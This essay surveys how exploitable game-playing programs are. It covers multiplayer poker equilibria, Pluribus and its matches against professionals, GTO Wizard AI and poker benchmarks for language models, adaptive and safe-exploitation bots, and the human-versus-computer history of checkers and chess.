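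In the simplest of these equilibria, the first two players start by checking. The third then bets with the 4 every time and bluffs with the 2 half the time. The first two players each lose 1/48 of a chip per hand, and the third wins 1/24.

Now suppose the second player starts betting every 4 but never bluffs. That is a beginner's error, because an opponent who noticed it would simply fold. But the other two keep to their equilibrium strategies, and the results change like this:

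- The first player, when holding the 3, calls such a bet half the time in case it is a bluff. It never is, so each call loses an extra chip. This costs the first player 1/24 of a chip per hand.
- The third player used to bluff with the 2 when the second player held the 4, and lost a chip when called. Now the second player bets first and the third player folds, which saves 1/24.
- The second player gains a chip from each bad call but no longer wins one from each failed bluff, and so breaks even.

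The first player's loss has tripled, from 1/48 to 1/16 of a chip per hand, and the third player's winnings have doubled, while the player who made the error is no worse off.

Szafron and colleagues show that even without making an error, the second player can move up to 1/96 of a chip per hand from the first player to the third by choosing among equilibrium strategies. The first player has no better reply. They also give a case in which all three play strategies from different equilibria, and the second player's loss rises from 1/48 to 1/32.

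### Strong bots at a table with reckless ones

Michael Bowling of the Alberta group told Bloomberg News about an experiment of this kind with larger stakes. His lab had two bots, both using its closest approximation to perfect play, compete against a third that raised recklessly. The reckless bot lost a little, one of the strong bots won a lot, and the other lost heavily. The article gives no figures and doesn't name the form of poker.

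The closest published experiment from the same university had a milder result. Abou Risk and Szafron used CFR, the self-play algorithm behind the two-player bots, to build bots for three-player limit hold'em. They seated two bots of the same design with one that always bet or raised, regardless of its cards. Over 1.2 million hands, the two strong bots won 413 and 393 mbb/hand, and the third lost 805. When the two strong bots had different designs, both still won, but one won about 760 mbb/hand and the other about 380.

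Each of the two strong bots lost heavily when it played alone against two reckless ones. The second reckless bot chose at random between calling and raising, also without looking at its cards. The strong bots lost 636 and 725 mbb/hand, more than the 500 a player loses by folding every hand. Yet each reckless bot lost at least 805 mbb/hand when it played alone against the two strong ones.

The strong bots may not have been close to an equilibrium, so equilibrium play may not be to blame for all of this. CFR isn't guaranteed to find an equilibrium with three players. When Abou Risk and Szafron tested it on toy games, it came very close in three-player Kuhn poker, but in three-player Leduc hold'em a best response could still gain about 0.12 antes per hand. Limit hold'em was too big for them to run that test. A cruder bot of theirs, which distinguished only between above-average and below-average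 hands, won 734 mbb/hand from the same reckless pair. The bots that lost badly to that pair came from the design that won the three-player event of the 2009 computer competition.

### How Pluribus worked

Brown and Sandholm worked with Facebook's AI lab to build Pluribus, a bot for six-player no-limit hold'em. Like Libratus, it started from a blueprint computed by CFR in self-play. This took eight days on one 64-core server, or 12,400 core hours, less than a thousandth of the computing used for Libratus's blueprint. Brown and Sandholm put the cost of renting that much computing at about $144.

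The blueprint could take so little computing because Pluribus worked out much of its strategy during play. From the second betting round on, it computed a new strategy for the situation it was in. Libratus had always solved to the end of the hand, but that takes far too long with several opponents still in, so Pluribus often had to stop partway and estimate the value of each stopping point.

A chess program can give a single value to each position where its search stops, but this doesn't work when players hide information. Suppose a rock-paper-scissors program looks only as far as its own move and assumes the opponent will play all three moves equally often. Every move then has an expected value of zero, so the program could choose rock every time. An opponent who switches to paper would then always win.

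At each stopping point, Pluribus's search therefore let every player still in the hand choose among four strategies for the rest of it. One was the blueprint. Each of the other three multiplied the blueprint's chance of one action (folding, calling or raising) by five, then scaled the total back to 100%. If the blueprint folds 20% of the time, calls 50% and raises 30%, the version that favours folding folds 1 / (1 + 0.5 + 0.3) ≈ 56% of the time. A lopsided plan does badly in this calculation because at least one of the four strategies exploits it. Brown and Sandholm (2019) estimate in *Supplementary Materials for Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* that looking only partway ahead cut the computing and memory needed by a factor of at least 100,000.

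Pluribus was less cautious than the two-player bots in some ways. It assumed that its opponents had reached the current round by playing as it would have played in their place. This is called "unsafe" solving, and it is risky even with two players. To reduce the risk, Pluribus solved from the start of the current betting round each time, so it didn't treat its opponents' choices within that round as fixed. In the first round, it mostly followed the blueprint and rounded unplanned raises to a nearby size. It computed a new strategy only if the raise was more than one big blind away from any planned size and no more than four players were left. Professionals had found a weakness in how Libratus rounded bets in the early rounds, and Pluribus, unlike Libratus, had no nightly repairs.

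### The matches against professionals

In 2019, Pluribus played against five professionals at a time, drawn from a group of 13. In a second format, five copies of it played against one professional. Every professional had won at least $1 million at poker. The table gives the results in mbb/hand, corrected for luck with AIVAT.

| Human side | Copies of Pluribus | Hands | Pluribus's margin | Standard error |
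|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five of 13 professionals | 1 | 10,000 | 47.7 | 25.0 |
| Darren Elias | 5 | 5,000 | 40.2 | 21.9 |
| Chris Ferguson | 5 | 5,000 | 25.2 | 20.2 |
| Linus Loeliger | 5 | 5,000 | 5 | 10 |

Loeliger's result comes from Facebook AI (2019) because he finished playing after the final version of the scientific paper was submitted. Many people considered him the world's best player of this form of poker, and his loss is too small to distinguish from a tie.

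Brown and Sandholm call the win over five humans statistically significant, with a p-value of 0.028. They used a one-tailed test, which checks only whether Pluribus was ahead and requires a margin of about 1.64 standard errors. Pluribus's margin was 1.91, just short of the 1.96 required by the usual two-sided test. The professionals had about equally strong evidence against Claudico in 2015, in a match that some called a tie. The estimate was also quite sensitive to a few hands. The humans played 13 more hands than planned, and including them would have raised the win rate from 47.7 to 50.9.

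Pluribus was also ahead in the matches against Elias and Ferguson, by 2.2 standard errors combined. Giving the two formats equal weight brings its overall lead to about 2.9 standard errors, so it was very probably winning.

But the formats test different things. When one human plays five copies of Pluribus, only the human departs from the bot's strategy, and in an equilibrium a player who deviates alone can't gain by it. That guarantee doesn't cover a table where five humans each play in their own way, so the five-human match is the real test of whether Pluribus can play well without one. That match also has the weaker statistical result when each format is taken as a whole.

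A bot can also win overall at a six-player table without beating every opponent. One of the 13 players won 142 mbb/hand over 9,121 hands, with a standard error of 86. That may well be luck, but the data don't rule out that this player was doing better than Pluribus.

### Looking for holes

The professionals did find weaknesses in an early version, such as bluffing too often. gwern, in *Pluribus*, a discussion thread from the time, quotes a press report in which Elias says of the spring tests, "You could find holes in the way it played." Before the matches that counted, the researchers took suggestions from him and other players, changed the program and retrained it. Afterwards, Elias said, "you couldn't find any holes".

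In remarks quoted in the same thread, Brown said the professionals didn't seem to have found weaknesses in the final version, or to expect to find any with more time. The bot's results showed no sign of getting worse over the 12 days of the five-human match. Another commenter, who had heard one of the participants speak by video, said the participant thought the bot "definitely had holes". This account is second-hand, and as gwern replied, nobody had exploited them.

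Facebook AI's claim that the matches gave the experts "ample time to search for weaknesses and adapt" seems generous. The 13 professionals shared 10,000 hands, a third of what each of Libratus's opponents had played alone, and the organisers asked them not to mention the experiment to anyone while it was running. Pluribus didn't adapt to its opponents, though, so anything they learned about it would have remained true.

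The players also had no special reason to study the bot, because their pay depended on their results against the whole table. An extra 10 mbb/hand was worth five cents a hand, whether it came from Pluribus or from a weaker human.

The organisers also asked the players not to collude, which the rules of poker already forbid. They gave the humans aliases, and the copies of Pluribus couldn't cooperate because they had no information about who they were playing. This was reasonable for a test of ordinary poker skill, but it leaves out collusion, the attack that equilibrium play is least able to withstand and that poker sites can't always prevent. Nobody has reported how much two cooperating professionals could have won from Pluribus.

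### Whether winning is enough

Brown and Sandholm answer the complaint about guarantees by arguing that, with more than two players, equilibrium strategies can be infeasible to compute and unwise to play, and that no other game-theoretic concept has convincingly replaced them. They therefore aim for a program that "empirically consistently defeats human opponents", including the best professionals. By that standard, the lack of a theoretical guarantee matters little if the program keeps winning.

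This is a good answer to anyone who says that bots need a guarantee to play six-player poker well. It doesn't show that they are unexploitable, because it is only about match results, and an exploitable bot can still win matches. Polaris, for example, beat professionals in 2008 with strategies that were still very exploitable.

Even without a settled definition, researchers could freeze five copies of Pluribus and train an adversary for the sixth seat, which would give a lower bound on what a lone opponent could gain. They could also train two or more adversaries to work together and measure how much the remaining copies lost. Brown and Sandholm report neither test, and outsiders couldn't run either one on the original program because its makers withheld the code, as they had with Libratus.

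Nobody appears to have published such a figure for Pluribus since. Kim and Sandholm's 2026 work on its hands was about correcting for luck, and makers of other multiplayer bots have also tended to rely on results against people. Brown moved on as soon as the matches were over. "We're going to close the books on poker now," he said in Scientific American's *Humans Fold*, "because this was the final milestone."

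## Poker bots in 2026: commercial solvers, language models and bots that adapt

Brown stopped working on poker in 2019, but others kept building poker bots. By 2026, players could study with commercial programs whose makers claimed near-perfect play. General-purpose language models had learned to play passably, and researchers were training bots to adjust to weak opponents. Nobody appears to have published a best-response test of any of these programs in full no-limit hold'em.

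### GTO Wizard AI

GTO Wizard sells study software to poker players. "GTO" stands for "game theory optimal", the players' term for equilibrium play. Like DeepStack, the company's program, GTO Wizard AI, combines neural networks with an equilibrium-finding algorithm and computes its strategy during play. It doesn't adjust to its opponents. According to *GTO Wizard Benchmark*, the company trained the program through self-play over hundreds of millions of hands, and it can handle any stack size or bet size.

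The main published evidence of GTO Wizard AI's strength is its 2022 win over Slumbot, by 19.4 bb/100 with a standard error of 4.1. The result leaves little doubt that it was the better program head-to-head, but playing Slumbot is a poor test of whether a program is hard to exploit. Local best response won 402 bb/100 from the 2016 version of Slumbot, about twenty times GTO Wizard AI's win rate against a later version.

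GTO Wizard nevertheless writes that its AI "plays a strategy with close to zero exploitability". The company gives no exploitability figure, proof or best-response test to support this claim about its own product, and no independent researcher appears to have published any. The claim is plausible because DeepStack used similar methods, and local best response could not beat it in a test its makers published.

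GTO Wizard could run the same test, since it has access to its program's full strategy. Outsiders can play the program through a public interface, but the published list of what it returns doesn't include the action probabilities that local best response needs, so they would have to train an adversary purely by playing against the program.

The claim also covers only two-player poker. With more players, equilibrium play carries no guarantee against losing in the long run. *More Powerful Than Ever* (Pitt, 2026) describes a feature, launched in September 2026, that solves the first betting round of tournament hands with up to nine players.

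Pitt also mentions that users can "nodelock" strategies: they fix how one player acts at a chosen point in a hand, and the software recomputes everyone else's play. A professional who suspects that a bot folds too often in some situation can use this to find the right response instead of working it out by hand. But the professional still has to discover the habit, which took Libratus's opponents days of play.

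### Language models against GTO Wizard AI

In March 2026 the company published tests of language models, general-purpose programs such as OpenAI's GPT series and Anthropic's Claude that learn mainly from text. Each model played 5,000 hands against GTO Wizard AI with stacks of 200 big blinds. It received a text description of the hand so far and replied with an action and a brief reason, without a calculator or poker software. For comparison, the company tested a few trivial programs, such as one that always folds.

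The table gives a selection of the results in bb/100. The luck-adjusted figures use AIVAT.

| Player | Luck-adjusted result | Standard error | Chips actually won |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3, highest reasoning setting | −16.0 | 3.0 | −26.3 |
| GPT-5.4, highest reasoning setting | −17.8 | 3.7 | +29.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −20.4 | 4.4 | +20.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −30.8 | 2.3 | −30.4 |
| Grok 4 | −60.0 | 7.7 | −85.7 |
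| Always folds | −64.6 | 1.7 | −63.1 |
| GPT-4 | −136.2 | 13.1 | −173.1 |
| Always checks or calls | −241.0 | 13.4 | −269.3 |
| Always goes all-in | −380.6 | 2.2 | −332.4 |

GPT-4 lost twice as fast as a player who folds every hand. GPT-5.3, which OpenAI released less than three years after GPT-4, lost at about the same rate as Slumbot had. The differences among the top three models are too small to rank them.

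GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 finished well ahead of GTO Wizard AI in chips, but those results overstated how well they played. GPT-5.4 won 29 bb/100 in chips. Averaging over all the hands that GTO Wizard AI might have held reduces this to 5.5. Subtracting 9.6 for lucky cards and 13.8 for GTO Wizard AI's random choices happening to suit GPT-5.4 leaves an AIVAT estimate of a 17.8 bb/100 loss. Luck hid this loss over 5,000 hands, which is more than most people would play against a bot before claiming to have beaten it.

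According to GTO Wizard's *AI Poker Leaderboard*, the company has tested every major language model and none has won. The detailed figures come from spring 2026, so newer models may do better.

Other leaderboards compare language models with one another. In Vals AI's *Poker Agent*, 17 models compete over 20,000 hands of no-limit hold'em at ten-seat tables. Google's *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* (2026) announced a heads-up no-limit tournament that would end in early February. As with the rock-heavy bot's tournament, a high rank against other models is poor evidence that a model is hard to exploit.

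Some of the models' errors are basic. GPT-5.3 misread about 2% of its hands, usually by mistaking two cards of different suits for cards of the same suit. In one hand, it held the ace of hearts and the six of spades but described them as having "strong suited playability". GPT-4 once concluded that both players had five of a kind when the shared cards included three fives.

GTO Wizard's researchers think such misreadings explain some of the gap but not all of it. The arithmetic supports this. GPT-5.3 lost 0.16 big blinds per hand, so if misreading 2% of its hands were the only cause, it would have to lose an average of eight big blinds on each misread hand, which is a lot for getting a suit wrong.

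### Mistakes that an equilibrium opponent does not punish

GPT-5.3's strategy also has a weakness that barely affects its score. When GTO Wizard AI raises before the flop, GPT-5.3 reraises only with its very best hands and calls with almost everything else. An observant opponent could therefore recognize a reraise as a sign of a strong hand and fold nearly everything in response. The researchers found that the models seem to look for the best action with the hand they hold, without considering how they would play the other hands they might hold.

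GTO Wizard AI can't take full advantage of this because it always plays its own approximation of an equilibrium. It makes money when an opponent takes an action that an equilibrium player would never take in that situation and that loses money even to someone who isn't trying to exploit it. It doesn't make money when an opponent takes a reasonable action too often or too rarely, which the researchers call a frequency mistake.

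Kuhn poker, a three-card game, shows why. In equilibrium, the second player calls a bet with the queen a third of the time. Suppose the first player bets with the jack. If the second player has the queen, the bet wins one chip two thirds of the time and loses two chips one third of the time, which averages zero. If the second player has the king, the bet loses two chips. Betting the jack therefore loses one chip on average, the same as checking it.

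The first player can therefore bluff with any proportion of jacks without losing more to this opponent. In one equilibrium, the first player bets every king and bluffs with a third of the jacks. Someone who follows that strategy but bluffs with every jack still loses 1/18 of a chip per hand to an equilibrium opponent, the same as a perfect player would in that seat.

An opponent who noticed the extra bluffs would call every bet when holding the queen. Half of those bets would now come from a jack and half from a king, so calling would break even, while folding would lose a chip. The player who bluffs too often would then lose 5/18 of a chip per hand, which is 4/18 more than at equilibrium. The strategy's exploitability is therefore 4/18, or about 0.22 chips per hand, although a match against an equilibrium bot would never have revealed it.

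GTO Wizard's researchers acknowledge that the benchmark evaluates only costly actions, and that measuring exploitability would require an opponent that adapts. GPT-5.3's loss of 16 bb/100 is therefore a lower bound on its exploitability, apart from measurement uncertainty. The researchers consider the models "likely highly exploitable", but they didn't test how much an adapting opponent would win.

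### Better results with expert rules or poker training

*PokerSkill*, from May 2026, describes a way to improve a language model's play without retraining it. Ordinary code first works out facts that models tend to get wrong, such as the strength of the hand, the kind of shared cards on the table and what the betting so far implies. It then selects relevant advice from a library that experienced players wrote.

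The code also limits the model's choices by giving each hand one budget for betting and another for calling, and earlier bets use up these budgets. For example, a player who has paired the highest shared card can typically bet in two of the three rounds after the flop is dealt and call in all three. The model chooses among the actions still allowed.

The table compares each model's results with and without this help, in bb/100 against GTO Wizard AI. The margins are one standard error.

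| Player | Ordinary instructions | With PokerSkill |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | −13.2 ± 2.5 | −5.7 ± 2.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −20.4 ± 4.4 | −8.0 ± 2.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | −17.0 ± 2.8 | −8.7 ± 6.4 |
| PokerSkill's rules with no language model | | −13.2 ± 1.9 |

The improvement is more than two standard errors for GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, but for Claude Opus 4.7 it could be luck. GPT-5.5 also did clearly better than the rules alone, so the model itself contributed to the result. The phrase "expert-level poker" in the paper's title goes further than the evidence, because no human expert played the same opponent.

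These scores reveal little about how exploitable a bot is. The version that uses the rules alone lost to GTO Wizard AI no faster than Slumbot did. Yet it always takes the first action the rules allow, and its code is public, so an opponent could work out what it would do with any hand and should be able to exploit it heavily.

In *SpinGPT*, Maugin and Cazenave (2025) trained a small language model for poker on 320,000 decisions that Maugin had made as a professional in three-player tournaments, where everyone starts with 25 big blinds. They tested the model against Slumbot with stacks of 200 big blinds. It lost heavily at first because it kept going all-in, which is often right with a short stack but disastrous with a deep one. After the researchers replaced each all-in with a smaller bet, the model won 13.4 bb/100 over 30,000 hands, with a 95% margin of error of 12.9.

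That quickly fixed an obvious weakness, which Slumbot had exposed without targeting it. The model still made other errors, including often entering pots by just matching the big blind, which Maugin and Cazenave consider a mistake with deep stacks.

They also collected other programs' results against Slumbot. AlphaHoldem, which learned by self-play, won 11.2 bb/100, and PokerGPT, another language model trained on poker hands, won 15.8. PokerGPT's stated margin of error of 4.9 after only 10,000 hands looks too small unless its makers corrected for luck, since the swings in SpinGPT's match imply a margin of about 22. Even so, several very different programs now seem able to beat Slumbot, so beating it has become weak evidence of near-perfect play.

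### What a bot can gain by adapting

GTO Wizard AI's match against the program that always folds shows how much a fixed strategy can give up. It would have won 75 bb/100 by raising every time, but it won only 64.6, roughly what one would expect if it folded about 14% of its hands from the small blind. The difference of about 10 bb/100 is twice a strong professional's usual win rate.

A bot that adapts could win that money, but it would have to risk losses to other opponents. Suppose a rock-paper-scissors bot plays paper in a share w of its games and chooses uniformly at random in the rest. On average, it gains 0.25w per game against the rock-heavy bot but would lose w per game to an opponent who always plays scissors.

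If the opponent must be one or the other, moving to paper helps on average only when the bot is more than 80% sure it is facing the rock-heavy bot. At 80%, the expected gain equals the expected loss (0.8 × 0.25w = 0.2 × w), whatever the size of w.

Restricted Nash response, introduced in 2007, finds better compromises. The bot builds a model of how its opponent plays, then solves a modified game in which the opponent has to follow the model with probability p and can do anything the rest of the time. The solution is an equilibrium strategy when p is 0 and the best response to the model when p is 1. For values in between, the bot profits from the opponent's apparent habits while limiting its losses to an opponent who is ready to punish it.

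For the rock-heavy bot and p = 0.75, the solution is to play paper two thirds of the time and rock one third.

| Strategy | Gain per game against the rock-heavy bot | Most it can lose per game |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform play | 0 | 0 |
| Uniform play with a third of games moved to paper | 0.083 | 0.333 |
| Two thirds paper, one third rock | 0.167 | 0.333 |
| Always paper | 0.25 | 1 |

The restricted response earns twice as much as the simple mixture for the same risk. Rock only breaks even against the rock-heavy bot, but it beats the scissors that an opponent would use to punish paper. The solution depends on p, however. If p is below two thirds, the solution is to play all three moves equally often, and if p is above eight ninths, it is to always play paper.

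### AlphaExploitem

*AlphaExploitem* (Murgoci, Spaan and Oren, 2026) trained a bot to recognise weak opponents from earlier hands. The bot builds on AlphaHoldem's design, which considers only the current hand, by adding a neural network that reads the record of previous hands against the same opponent. During training, it played strong past versions of itself, a wider selection of its past versions, and a set of deliberately bad players. The bad players included one that raised 95% of the time, one that always called, and one that almost always folded.

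The researchers tested the bot on Kuhn poker and Leduc hold'em. In Leduc, it won 1.10 big blinds per hand from the bad players it had trained against and 1.16 from new ones. When the researchers hid the earlier hands from it, its winnings fell to 0.54 and 0.52, so about half of its profit came from what it had learned about each opponent. In Kuhn poker, it won 0.38 from the familiar players and only 0.10 from the new ones, and hiding the earlier hands reduced these to 0.09 and 0.03.

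To check that the bot had not become weak in the process, Murgoci and colleagues played it against an equilibrium strategy. In Leduc it came close to breaking even, and they conclude that it exploits weak players without doing worse against equilibrium opponents. But an equilibrium opponent doesn't punish frequency mistakes, so a bot that bluffs far too often could pass this check, just as it could pass GTO Wizard's benchmark. Leduc is small enough to compute an exact best response to the bot, but the main experiments don't include one.

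They also acknowledge that they didn't measure how the bot does against opponents who change their play in response to it. Such an opponent could pretend to have a weakness and wait for the bot to adjust.

### Exploitable by choice

Bots like this weaken the prediction that poker bots will soon be unexploitable, even if methods for approximating an equilibrium keep improving. An owner may choose to leave a bot exploitable so that it wins more from weak players, as PULPO's makers did in 2010, because weak players are common and opponents who could exploit the bot are rare.

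A bot that exploits an opponent's errors can limit how exploitable it becomes. Researchers studying safe exploitation look for ways to profit from those errors without risking more than a set amount. In a version that Ganzfried and Sandholm studied, that amount depends on what has happened in the match so far. Similarly, Libratus could safely give back what an opponent had lost through earlier errors.

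Li and Huang published a more direct method in July 2026, in which the bot calculates its own exploitability before it changes strategy. It works as follows in Leduc:

1. The bot counts how often the opponent takes each action in 12 types of situation. It treats a frequency as a habit only when the data place it more than ten percentage points from equilibrium, after allowing for chance.
2. It builds a cautious model of the opponent, using the smallest deviation that is consistent with the data.
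3. It calculates restricted responses to this model for different values of p.
4. Before using one of these strategies, it computes an exact best response to it. If the best response would win more than a chosen budget, such as 0.15 chips per hand, the bot rejects the strategy.

The last step doesn't use the model of the opponent. If that model is wrong, the bot may miss a profit or choose a strategy that loses money, but its average loss per hand cannot exceed the budget, apart from a small numerical error. This holds even against an opponent who knows exactly what the bot is about to do.

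Li and Huang tested the self-checking bot against 24 flawed opponents for 800 hands each. In the last fifth of the hands, it gained 0.209 chips per hand more than an equilibrium strategy would have. A simpler bot used the same model but played the best response to it half the time and an equilibrium strategy otherwise. It gained about the same, 0.227, but became exploitable for as much as 2.04 chips per hand, against 0.15 for the self-checking bot. A similar comparison in rock-paper-scissors showed a much smaller difference in risk.

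They also tested the trick of pretending to have a weakness. An opponent played badly in a consistent way, waited for the bot to adjust, and then switched to the best response to its new strategy. The bot lost an average of 0.009 chips per hand with a budget and 1.25 without one. Changing styles mid-match, as a reader of Econlib's post suggested in 2007, therefore works in this game against a bot that adapts freely, but it gains almost nothing against one with a budget.

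Playing safely limits the bot's gains. A bot that knew each opponent's strategy exactly and played the best response would have gained 1.169 chips per hand, more than five times as much. Much of the difference arises because evidence accumulates slowly. Twelve of the opponents had small errors spread over the whole game instead of one or two blunders. The bot found something to exploit in one of these twelve after 800 hands, five after 2,400 and seven after 5,000.

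A bot can miss even large errors if they come up rarely. In a slightly bigger version of Leduc, with 780 decision points instead of 288, three opponents made blunders that a best response could exploit for at least 1.3 chips per hand. The bot gained nothing from these blunders in 800 hands because it didn't see the relevant situation often enough.

The bot's owner chooses the size of the budget. Against a subset of six opponents, doubling it from 0.15 to 0.30 raised the bot's gain from 0.160 to 0.234 chips per hand, but also raised its exploitability from 0.150 to 0.254. An owner who wants to earn more from weak players therefore has a reason to allow more exploitability. Safe exploitation limits the bot's exploitability but does not eliminate it.

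Nobody can yet enforce such a ceiling exactly in full no-limit hold'em, because the game is too large for the best-response check, which takes three milliseconds in Leduc. A hold'em bot would need either a looser guarantee or an estimate from an adversary, which could miss the worst case.

Adapting well is also harder at that scale. For an honours thesis at NYU Shanghai, Li (2026) built CEO-Poker, a bot for heads-up no-limit hold'em. It models its opponent and shifts between a cautious strategy and an exploitative one, but it did not beat Slumbot.

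## Chess and checkers: how long the human edge lasted

People who think bots will soon be unexploitable often point to chess and checkers, where strong players beat the programs for decades and now have no realistic chance. Neither game involves luck or hidden information, so perfect play by both sides always leads to the same result, either a win for one side or a draw. A program is unexploitable if it always gets at least that result.

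If a chess program always plays the same move in the same position, an opponent who finds one winning sequence can repeat it and win every time. Changing the program between games prevents this, and programmers did so in the most famous matches. By contrast, the weakness left in Cepheus, the limit poker program, makes it lose almost nothing per hand.

### Chinook against Marion Tinsley

The first claim that a computer had mastered checkers was based on a single game. In the early 1960s, Arthur Samuel's program beat Robert Nealey. IBM called Nealey a former Connecticut champion, but he did not win that title until 1966, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020). People exaggerated the win until they were calling checkers "solved", and most researchers moved on to chess.

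Jonathan Schaeffer and his colleagues at the University of Alberta started work on Chinook in 1989, aiming to beat the world checkers champion, Marion Tinsley. In *Marion Tinsley*, Schaeffer (1996) counted only seven games that Tinsley lost in his last 45 years. Two of those losses were to Chinook, in a match in London in August 1992. Tinsley still won the match, with four wins and 33 draws.

Three of Chinook's losses came from mistakes in the opening, and the fourth was a forfeit in a drawn position. Before the rematch, the team worked on several weaknesses:

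- **Openings.** They obtained a large database of opening moves from another programmer. Chinook spent months checking it and corrected several hundred positions.
- **Tactics.** About half of Chinook's serious misjudgements involved one trick, in which a player gives up one piece to capture two. The team worked out eight million versions of it in advance. Together with two simpler fixes, this removed about 75% of the major errors.
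- **Endgames.** They repaired errors in Chinook's tables of exact endgame results and extended the tables to 148 billion positions.
- **Speed.** A faster computer let Chinook look at least two moves further ahead.

Before the 1994 rematch, Tinsley said he had worked out Chinook's weaknesses and could exploit them, but he had studied an older version. The team had hidden the new opening moves during public games and changed how the program scored positions, and they thought most of his preparation was probably wasted. His method might have worked against the older version.

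The first six games in Boston were draws, although Tinsley nearly lost the second. He then resigned the match and the title because of his health, and doctors diagnosed cancer the following week, according to the University of Alberta. Chinook became the first program to win a human world championship in any game, but it had never beaten Tinsley in a match. Schaeffer (2019) wrote that Tinsley's words of resignation still haunted him 25 years later.

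Don Lafferty, whom the team considered the second-best human player, stepped in and drew a 20-game match against Chinook, with one win each. He won his game because of a programming error. While fixing a flaw exposed in games against Tinsley, the team had typed "and" instead of "or" in Chinook's checkers knowledge, and nobody noticed for two months. The case for bots depends on makers fixing the errors that opponents expose, but this fix introduced a new error.

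That was Chinook's only loss in 152 games against masters and grandmasters in 1994 and 1995. It won a second match against Lafferty with one win and 31 draws. The best human had stayed ahead of Chinook for about five years after the project began.

### A mistake that took sixty moves to show

Tinsley's win over Chinook in a 1990 exhibition match shows how a person could beat a program that calculated far more than he did.

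Chinook chose its moves by searching through each move it could make, each reply, each answer to that reply, and so on to a certain depth. It then scored the final positions with a formula, called an evaluation function, and worked backward, assuming each side would choose its best move. Anything beyond that depth, which programmers call the horizon, could affect the choice only if the formula accounted for it.

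In the tenth game, Schaeffer played Chinook's tenth move, and Tinsley immediately said, "You're going to regret that." Chinook was searching twenty moves ahead and rated its own position as better. Several moves later it rated the game as even, then a few moves after that it rated Tinsley as ahead, and the team eventually resigned. Tinsley's notes show that he had seen the win on move 11, right after the mistake. Schaeffer says Chinook would have had to search sixty moves ahead to find that its tenth move lost.

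A faster computer could not have closed that gap. Programs use a method called alpha-beta search to skip moves that cannot affect the result. If each position offers b moves, this method must still examine at least about b^(d/2) positions to look d moves ahead. With only three moves per position, going from 20 moves to 60 would multiply the work by

3^(60/2) / 3^(20/2) = 3^20 ≈ 3.5 billion

Schaeffer attributes Tinsley's judgement to decades of studying positions, which let him recognise a bad one at a glance without needing to calculate all of this.

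Endgame tables list the exact result of every position they cover, so once Chinook's search reached one of those positions, it could identify a win even if it took another hundred moves. In the decisive game of the second Lafferty match, in 1995, Lafferty headed for an ending that he thought he could draw. Chinook had calculated that ending many moves earlier, and it won.

### What solving checkers guarantees

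The Alberta team solved checkers on April 29, 2007, almost 13 years after Chinook won the title. In *Checkers Is Solved*, Schaeffer, Burch and colleagues (2007) proved that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw. Their program can get at least a draw with either colour against any opponent, so its exploitability from the standard starting position is exactly zero, whereas Cepheus's strategy is an approximation.

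They worked from both ends of the game. They calculated the exact result of all 39 trillion positions with up to ten pieces, starting with one piece, then two, and so on. Other programs searched forward from the opening until they reached positions with known results.

The forward search took roughly 10^14 steps. It could skip most of the game's 5 × 10^20 positions because proving that White can draw requires only one good answer to each Black move. For one of Black's seven possible first moves, the team showed that perfect play leads to a draw, since White has a reply that draws and Black gets at least a draw after each of White's other replies. For the other six first moves, they only had to show that Black can't win.

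The guarantee doesn't cover every tournament game, because players find the standard opening boring and organisers choose the first three moves at random. The team had to solve only 19 of the roughly 300 three-move openings, and Black loses one of those 19 even if both sides play perfectly.

The proof also doesn't always show how to win after the opponent makes a mistake. A program that followed it could draw from a winning position, much as an equilibrium poker bot can miss chances to profit from a weak player.

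Schaeffer and colleagues expected chess to remain unsolved for a long time. They estimated that it has between 10^40 and 10^50 positions, about the square of the number in checkers.

### From Deep Blue to the last human win

In 1968 David Levy, a Scottish chess master, bet that no program would beat him within ten years. He won the bet in 1978 and beat the world computer chess champion 4–0 in 1984. In 1989 he lost 4–0 to Deep Thought, which had won a tournament game against a grandmaster the year before.

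Chess programs caught up with ordinary masters before they caught up with the best human players. The annual Aegon tournaments in The Hague pitted equal numbers of humans and programs against each other. The humans won 58% of the points in 1992, 50% in 1994 and 46% in 1996. Yet in both 1996 and 1997, one human won all six games and no program finished higher than fourth.

The table lists the main matches against world-class players from 1996 onward. A win counts as one point and a draw as half.

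| Date | Human side | Program | Human score–program score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 | Garry Kasparov | Deep Blue | 4–2 |
| 1997 | Garry Kasparov | Deep Blue, updated | 2½–3½ |
| 2002 | Vladimir Kramnik | Deep Fritz | 4–4 |
| January 2003 | Garry Kasparov | Deep Junior | 3–3 |
| November 2003 | Garry Kasparov | X3D Fritz | 2–2 |
| 2004 | Three grandmasters | Hydra, Fritz, Deep Junior | 3½–8½ |
| 2005 | Michael Adams | Hydra | ½–5½ |
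| November 2005 | Three former champions | Hydra, Fritz, Junior | 4–8 |
| 2006 | Vladimir Kramnik | Deep Fritz | 2–4 |

The 1997 match is the most famous, but it is weak evidence that Deep Blue was the better player. Only three of the six games were decisive, and Deep Blue won two of them. If the two sides had been equally strong, Deep Blue would have won at least two of three decisive games half the time.

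The rules also let IBM's team change Deep Blue between games, and the team said it had done so to fix weaknesses that the match revealed. Kasparov had asked to see the program's recent games before the match, but IBM refused, even though its team could study hundreds of his.

Kramnik drew with Deep Fritz in 2002, even though he had much better conditions for finding a weakness. The program's makers froze its code before the match and gave him a copy to practise against for several months. In long games he could stop overnight and analyse the position with his copy. No other match in the table gave a strong player such a good chance to study a fixed chess program.

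On November 21, 2005, Ruslan Ponomariov beat Fritz in the last known human win against a top program under normal tournament conditions. Major matches between humans and programs ended after Kramnik lost in 2006. "The science is done," said Monty Newborn, a computer scientist at McGill University.

The lack of human wins since then partly reflects a lack of serious attempts, but games with a handicap suggest that programs really are stronger. In 2008 the program Rybka narrowly lost to the grandmaster Vadim Milov when it started with less material, but in their two games on equal terms it won one and drew the other. In 2020 the grandmaster David Smerdon beat the program Komodo 5–1 when Komodo started each game without one of its knights.

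### How anti-computer chess works

Players who wanted to beat a chess program tried to reach positions where the important consequences lay further ahead than the program could search. They avoided open positions with many captures and threats, which a program can calculate better than any person.

Closed positions, where the two sides' pawns block each other, suited human players better. Neither side may be able to force anything for a long time, so a player can spend twenty moves bringing pieces to one side of the board before opening it with a pawn move. A program that looks only ten moves ahead for each side may find nothing but harmless manoeuvres and leave its pieces in the wrong place. By the time its search reaches the attack, it may be too late to defend.

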